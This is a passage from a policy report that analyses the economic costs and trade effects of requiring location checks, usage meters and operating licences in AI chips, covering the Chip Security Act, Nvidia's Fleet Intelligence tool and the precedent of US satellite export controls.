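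The benefits may also go mostly to universities that already have the most resources. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that researchers at top American research universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on national systems between 2014 and 2023. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) reports that 86% of German universities have their own computing cluster, compared with only 21% of the more teaching-focused universities of applied sciences. Twelve of Germany's 87 academic clusters require outside users to submit a proposal for expert review, which favours researchers with the time and experience to write one.

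While chips are sold out, a government that buys them for researchers mostly takes them from other buyers. It buys too few to raise world prices noticeably. Grants for renting compute would have a similar effect, but researchers would have to compete for capacity each time rents rose. The B200's rent doubled in six weeks in the spring of 2026, which halved the time on that chip that a fixed grant could pay for. Researchers with guaranteed time on a public machine were unaffected.

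## Would safety features required in chips drive buyers away?

Buyers would probably accept a cheap location check, which Nvidia already requires of some customers. A chip that stops working unless a foreign government renews its licence would be much harder to sell. Direct evidence is scarce because these requirements are new. Most of what economists know about chip rules comes from tariffs, price floors and export controls, which leave the chip unchanged.

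A feature that lets someone verify or limit a chip's use costs money to build and run. This is an ordinary compliance cost, and it hardly raises the price while chips are sold out. But the feature may also make the chip worth less to the buyer, an effect the trade studies barely cover. Suppose a company expects a chip to last five years and sees a 2% chance each year that a foreign government will disable it for good. On average, the company would lose about 5% of the chip's working life, so it would pay at least 5% less.

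### Location checks, usage reports and operating licences

| Feature | Readiness | Who bears the cost at first |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification | in use as software on some existing chips | Nvidia, which gives the software away, and data centres, which run it |
| Usage reports from cloud records | usable now where cloud companies cooperate | cloud companies |
| Usage meter inside the chip | no working prototype | chipmakers |
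| Renewable operating licence | needs research and development | chipmakers, and buyers through the risk of a stoppage |

One form of location verification measures delay. A trusted server sends the chip a random message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be within about 500 kilometres. A round trip to Shenzhen, 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler cannot shorten that delay, but anyone who extracted the secret key could answer from a computer near the server.

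Nvidia's tool, Fleet Intelligence, estimates the location of GPUs from signal delay and data about the servers (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). On 30 November Nvidia made the tool compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States. It is free (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*), but customers have to install it and answer questions about the results. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*), which is about a week of Nvidia's recent shipments.

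From usage reports, a regulator could learn how much computing a customer did, and perhaps whether it was training a model. Cloud companies already keep much of this information for billing. Ansari describes software that identified AI training from such data with 95% accuracy. At that rate, it would misclassify about 50 of every 1,000 jobs. Nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work, and cloud records do not cover companies that own their chips.

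A meter inside the chip could fill that gap. One design that Ansari reviews spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would add at most 0.5% to the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Processor silicon accounts for about a seventh of an AI chip's component costs, so the extra silicon would raise those costs by less than 0.1%, not counting design work.

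Lost performance could cost far more. A second design puts a guard processor between the chip and everything it communicates with, and Ansari found no published estimate of how much this would slow the chip. If the loss were 5%, a customer would need about 5% more chips to do the same work. The cheapest design reuses counters already in the H100, but engineers designed them to find faults, and an owner could tamper with them.

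Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, and that another 4 years would pass before enough chips had them. If a company delayed a new chip by three months to add one, buyers would get about 8% less computing for their money during the delay, assuming performance per dollar doubles every two years.

The most restrictive feature would be a renewable operating licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report based on a workshop of hardware-security and policy researchers, describes a chip that performs operations only if it holds a valid licence, which it checks cryptographically. The buyer would pay the full price at the start but need someone else's permission to keep using the chip. A stoppage would be expensive, since on Epoch AI's cost model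 a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $23 million a day whether or not its chips are running.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require location verification for exported AI chips. As of 9 December 2026, it was close to passing but not yet law.

Members of the House introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reported that it would go into the Senate's annual defence bill with two other chip measures. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (Techkoll, 2026) lists the Chip Security Act among the defence bill's contents. *US House set to consider defense bill with new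 China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote within days.

The committee's version gives the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to put the first requirements in place, according to Legis1, a website that tracks legislation. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the Senate version would also require licence holders to report chips that have been diverted or tampered with, and would add stronger protections in a later phase.

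The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) may not require a new feature in the chip. It allows several methods of compliance, including inspections at the customer's site, certificates from American companies that keep secure control of their chips, and delay-based checks using software or firmware. An exporter that chose inspections would pay for staff and travel but would not have to change the product. The draft also lets the Commerce Department accept other methods, so the cost will depend heavily on the department's regulations.

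In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately said the company could carry out the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Fleet Intelligence now makes it hard to argue that location checks are impossible, although a determined smuggler might still defeat them.

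Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. Trust would be a much bigger problem under that bill than under the present act.

### Why buyers might choose other suppliers

Design-out means replacing a country's components to escape its rules. A foreign bank or government that fears American monitoring might buy a slower chip from someone else, even at the same price. If enough buyers did so, rival chipmakers would gain the revenue to improve their chips.

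In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that building a kill switch or backdoor into a chip would be a gift to hackers, because anyone who found it could use it. He compared the idea to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government encryption device that gave officials a way to read users' messages and that few people bought. Nvidia had a commercial reason to object, and Reber's warning applies much more strongly to operating licences than to a tool that only reports where a chip is.

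The mere suspicion that chips contain tracking features can affect buyers. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for such features. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any backdoor. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20, even though the Chip Security Act had not passed. China's government also had a domestic chip industry to protect, so its reaction does not show how a buyer without that motive would behave. A year later it denounced the three American chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

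CSIS has suggested that European or Israeli firms could gain if American chips carried tracking features and theirs did not. These firms would first have to design a chip that could compete with Nvidia's, persuade customers to rewrite their software, and secure manufacturing capacity at TSMC and high-bandwidth memory. Because US export rules cover many foreign chips made with American tools, Washington might be able to impose the same requirement on these competitors' chips.

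A buyer who wants to escape American rules completely needs chips from a supply chain without American technology. Huawei comes closest, but it cannot even meet demand in China. This limits how far buyers can replace American chips in the next few years, but it may not in the 2030s, when on-chip meters and licences might become common.

While chips are sold out, Nvidia can also replace a distrustful customer with another. Once supply catches up with demand, its own tracking requirement will provide the first real test of whether such features drive buyers away. If neoclouds in the Gulf or Southeast Asia start ordering from other suppliers while similar American companies stay with Nvidia, distrust would be a likely cause. But it would be difficult to separate distrust from the effects of the November rule on remote access, because Nvidia introduced its requirement only 11 days after that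 rule took effect.

### Could verified chips be sold to more countries?

Supporters argue that location checks would increase exports, because a government that can see where chips are has less reason to ban sales. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the act, says that without checks BIS must either impose broad restrictions, which help Chinese suppliers, or approve more exports and accept smuggling. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports the same argument about sales to Malaysia and Indonesia. Some industry groups expect the act to hurt American sales abroad, but companies that wrote in support of it disagree.

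Whether location checks help chip sellers depends on what the checks replace. Suppose a government would otherwise bar the buyers of 10 in every 100 chips. If location checks keep those buyers but put off the buyers of 2 chips, sellers lose 2 sales instead of 10. If the government imposes both measures, sellers could lose all 12.

So far the United States is adding checks to its restrictions. Chris McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld that the defence bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation before Vera Rubin, to China for 18 months and require licences for remote access. O'Gara and colleagues themselves doubt that verification would soon open closed markets, because governments would need extremely high confidence in it. They think it is more likely to keep controls from spreading to more countries. BIS could test this in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand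 and Brazil by waiving the new licence requirement for data centres that pass regular location checks.

### What happened to American satellites

Between 1999 and 2014 the United States put commercial satellites under the same export controls as weapons, and some foreign buyers looked for satellites without American parts. Critics of chip rules cite this case more often than any other.

The rule followed a series of failed Chinese launches of American-built satellites. Congress concluded that American companies investigating the failures had helped China improve its rockets. From March 1999, Congress moved satellites and their parts from the Commerce Department's export rules to the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Even sales to allies now needed an arms-export licence. A single ITAR-controlled part in a European satellite gave the US government a say over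 where its owner could launch it, and the government did not allow launches from China.

The European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space responded with an "ITAR-free" satellite, designed without the controlled American parts. Operators could launch it on Chinese rockets, which were cheaper than Western ones. The European Space Agency also paid for European versions of American components. In 2013 the American company Aeroflex settled charges that it had exported controlled electronics without licences. Some of its parts had ended up in the Thales satellites, so the "ITAR-free" label was wrong in some cases. Thales then stopped offering the product.

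American manufacturers lost market share over this period, but the size of the loss depends on the measure. Ryan Zelnio, in *The effects of export control on the space industry* (2006), put the average American share at 83% before 1999 and 50% afterwards. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, reported a fall from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005.

Estimates of lost sales vary even more. In a 2007 survey by the Commerce Department and the US Air Force, space companies blamed the rules for $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006, or about $590 million a year. The trade association estimated losses of $21 billion between 1999 and 2009, or around $2 billion a year. Both figures come from companies that wanted looser rules.

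The 2007 survey also put the industry's compliance costs at about $49 million a year, roughly a twelfth of the sales that companies reported losing. Even if companies exaggerated those losses several times over, lost sales cost them more than compliance did. For AI chips, this suggests that the price of a tracking feature is a poor measure of its full cost, which includes lost sales.

Other changes could explain much of the lost market share. American companies had built large satellite fleets for mobile phones in the late 1990s, and orders collapsed when several operators went bankrupt. European manufacturers merged and became stronger. Operators worldwide typically ordered only about 20 large communications satellites a year, so a single contract could move a company's share by five percentage points. Thales sold only a handful of ITAR-free satellites, so deliberate avoidance of ITAR-controlled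 parts accounts for a small part of the decline. Delays and uncertainty over licences may have mattered more.

Comparing market shares before and after the rule was relaxed does not give a clear answer either, because the market changed in other ways. Congress let the President relax the rule in 2013, and most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's rules in November 2014. Orders for large communications satellites fell sharply soon afterwards, and SpaceX began building thousands of small ones for itself.

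Satellites differ from AI chips in two ways. European companies already made satellites about as good as American ones, so buyers lost little by switching, while buyers who give up Nvidia's chips today lose far more. But an operating licence would let the US government watch or disable a chip after its sale, a power ITAR did not give it over satellites. The satellite case is good evidence that licensing can drive customers away, but it does not show how strongly chip buyers would react to remote control.

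### Ways to limit the harm

Researchers and companies have proposed several ways to reduce the economic damage. The evidence for them comes mostly from other kinds of rule.

Rules with a narrow scope are the easiest to justify. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips made in 2023, or one in 400,000. A rule that covers only those chips would leave phones, cars and household goods alone. The satellite rules, by contrast, treated minor parts as weapons. But buyers can sometimes work around a narrow rule. O'Gara and colleagues mention customers who connected large numbers of gaming cards to train AI, against Nvidia's terms of service.

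Agreement among producer countries would leave buyers with fewer suppliers to switch to. Europe did not copy the American satellite rules, which is why Thales could sell an alternative. Other countries likewise sold more chipmaking equipment to China after 2022. An agreement on AI chips between the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would cover nearly every step of advanced production outside China. But allies may resent pressure to join. The MATCH Act, another part of the defence bill, would push them to restrict more equipment sales, and McGuire says Congress softened the original version.

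Advance notice of a rule lets companies avoid waste. Nvidia had to write off H20 chips and supplies when the United States restricted them without warning, whereas 3M gave chipmakers three years to replace its coolants. The 180 days in the Chip Security Act look manageable for inspections or software, but would be far too short for a meter or licence inside the chip, because engineers have not yet developed either. However, long notice could let Chinese buyers stockpile chips before a restriction begins.

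Regular review matters because AI changes quickly. Ansari reports that the computing power used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a threshold set at the size of today's largest training runs would be a sixteenth of the largest after two years, so a narrow rule would soon cover many more developers. Congress had written the satellite controls into law, and officials could not move satellites back to the Commerce Department's list until Congress changed the law 14 years later. The 18-month limit on the proposed Blackwell ban would at least force Congress to revisit it. Reviews at fixed dates would also let companies plan, unlike the sudden reversals on the H20.
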